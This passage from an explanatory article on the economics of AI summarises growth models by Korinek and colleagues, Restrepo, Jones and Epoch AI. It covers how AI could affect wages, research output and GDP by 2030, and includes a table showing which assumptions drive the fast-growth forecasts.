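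The economist Pascual Restrepo extends this to a model economy where AI can do all the work that growth depends on. As Agrawal and colleagues describe it, people's wages may eventually approach the cost of the computing needed to copy their work. An employer would then save little by replacing any one person with AI, even though AI had made the whole economy much richer.

### If AI speeds up invention

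Substitutes would matter even less if AI greatly increased the rate of invention, because the gains would then extend to work that AI does not do itself. But in Korinek and colleagues' model, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario.

Part of the reason is how they model research. They assume that the share of GDP spent on research follows the same path with or without AI. If AI raises GDP by 5%, research also gets 5% more resources, which raises TFP growth from 1% a year to at most 1.05%. New ideas then take decades to have their full effect. The researchers think their estimate is probably a lower bound, because the model leaves out some ways that better ideas could lead to better AI.

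In their equation, if AI doubled the amount of useful research overnight, ideas would at first grow by 3.34% a year instead of 1.67%. That growth would then slow, because each further idea is harder to find. Workers would be about 7% more productive after five years than without the extra research, and eventually about 27% more productive. These gains are far larger than those in the three scenarios, but a one-time doubling of research would not cause explosive growth.

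According to Agrawal and colleagues, the economist Ben Jones finds that even with unlimited intelligence, research would still have to wait for physical experiments, official approval and people's willingness to use the results. An AI that could help with most stages of research would therefore be more useful than one that was brilliant at a single stage. In drug development, for example, a list of promising molecules saves little time if each one still has to go through years of trials.

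AI may also change which ideas researchers pursue. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. More productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, so AI may not have caused the whole difference in output.

The paper's model offers a possible reason why companies might choose safer projects. A risky invention pays off only if its inventor can sell it for long enough before a better one replaces it. When AI helps every competitor invent faster, that time gets shorter. Companies in the model turn to small improvements once automation passes a certain level. Overall growth can still rise, because small improvements come more often, but it can also slow.

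### What the forecasts of rapid growth depend on

In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15.4% a year at the start of 2030. Acemoglu cites similar scenarios from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their baseline, GDP doubles in ten years, which means average growth of about 7% a year. In a more aggressive case, it quadruples, which takes about 15% a year.

The simple version of Korinek and colleagues' formula shows which assumptions matter most in the extreme scenario. Each row below changes only one assumption.

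| Change to the extreme scenario | Rise in TFP by 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Other software gets credit for a quarter of AI's advantage | 10.8% |
| AI affects 20% of people's work instead of 50% | 5.8% |
| AI raises productivity by 35% instead of 123% | 5.4% |
| People use AI for 20% of the affected work instead of 60% | 4.8% |

Giving other software a quarter of the credit matters less than any of the other three changes. Slower adoption matters most. The scenario depends on very fast adoption, from 10% of the affected work in mid-2026 to 60% three and a half years later. Korinek and colleagues note that earlier technologies usually spread much more slowly, although people have taken up chatbots unusually quickly.

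The forecast also depends on the supply of equipment. If investors provide extra capital much less readily than the researchers assume, GDP in 2030 is 21% above the path without AI instead of 32%. If capital is available without limit at the old rate of return, GDP is 43% higher. Average wages vary even more, from 9% lower in the first case to 30% higher in the second. A shortage of electricity or chips could therefore reduce the gain by more than better ordinary software would.

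GATE, a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI, starts from the supply of computing. Spending on chips and better algorithms lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. Growth can become very fast in such a model, but only if AI can do almost all the work that production needs.

In forecasts of this kind, substitutes mainly delay the gains from AI. If substitutes reduced the GDP gain in the extreme scenario by a quarter, AI would have raised GDP by 24% by the start of 2030 instead of 32%. With growth above 15% a year, the economy would make up the difference in about six months.
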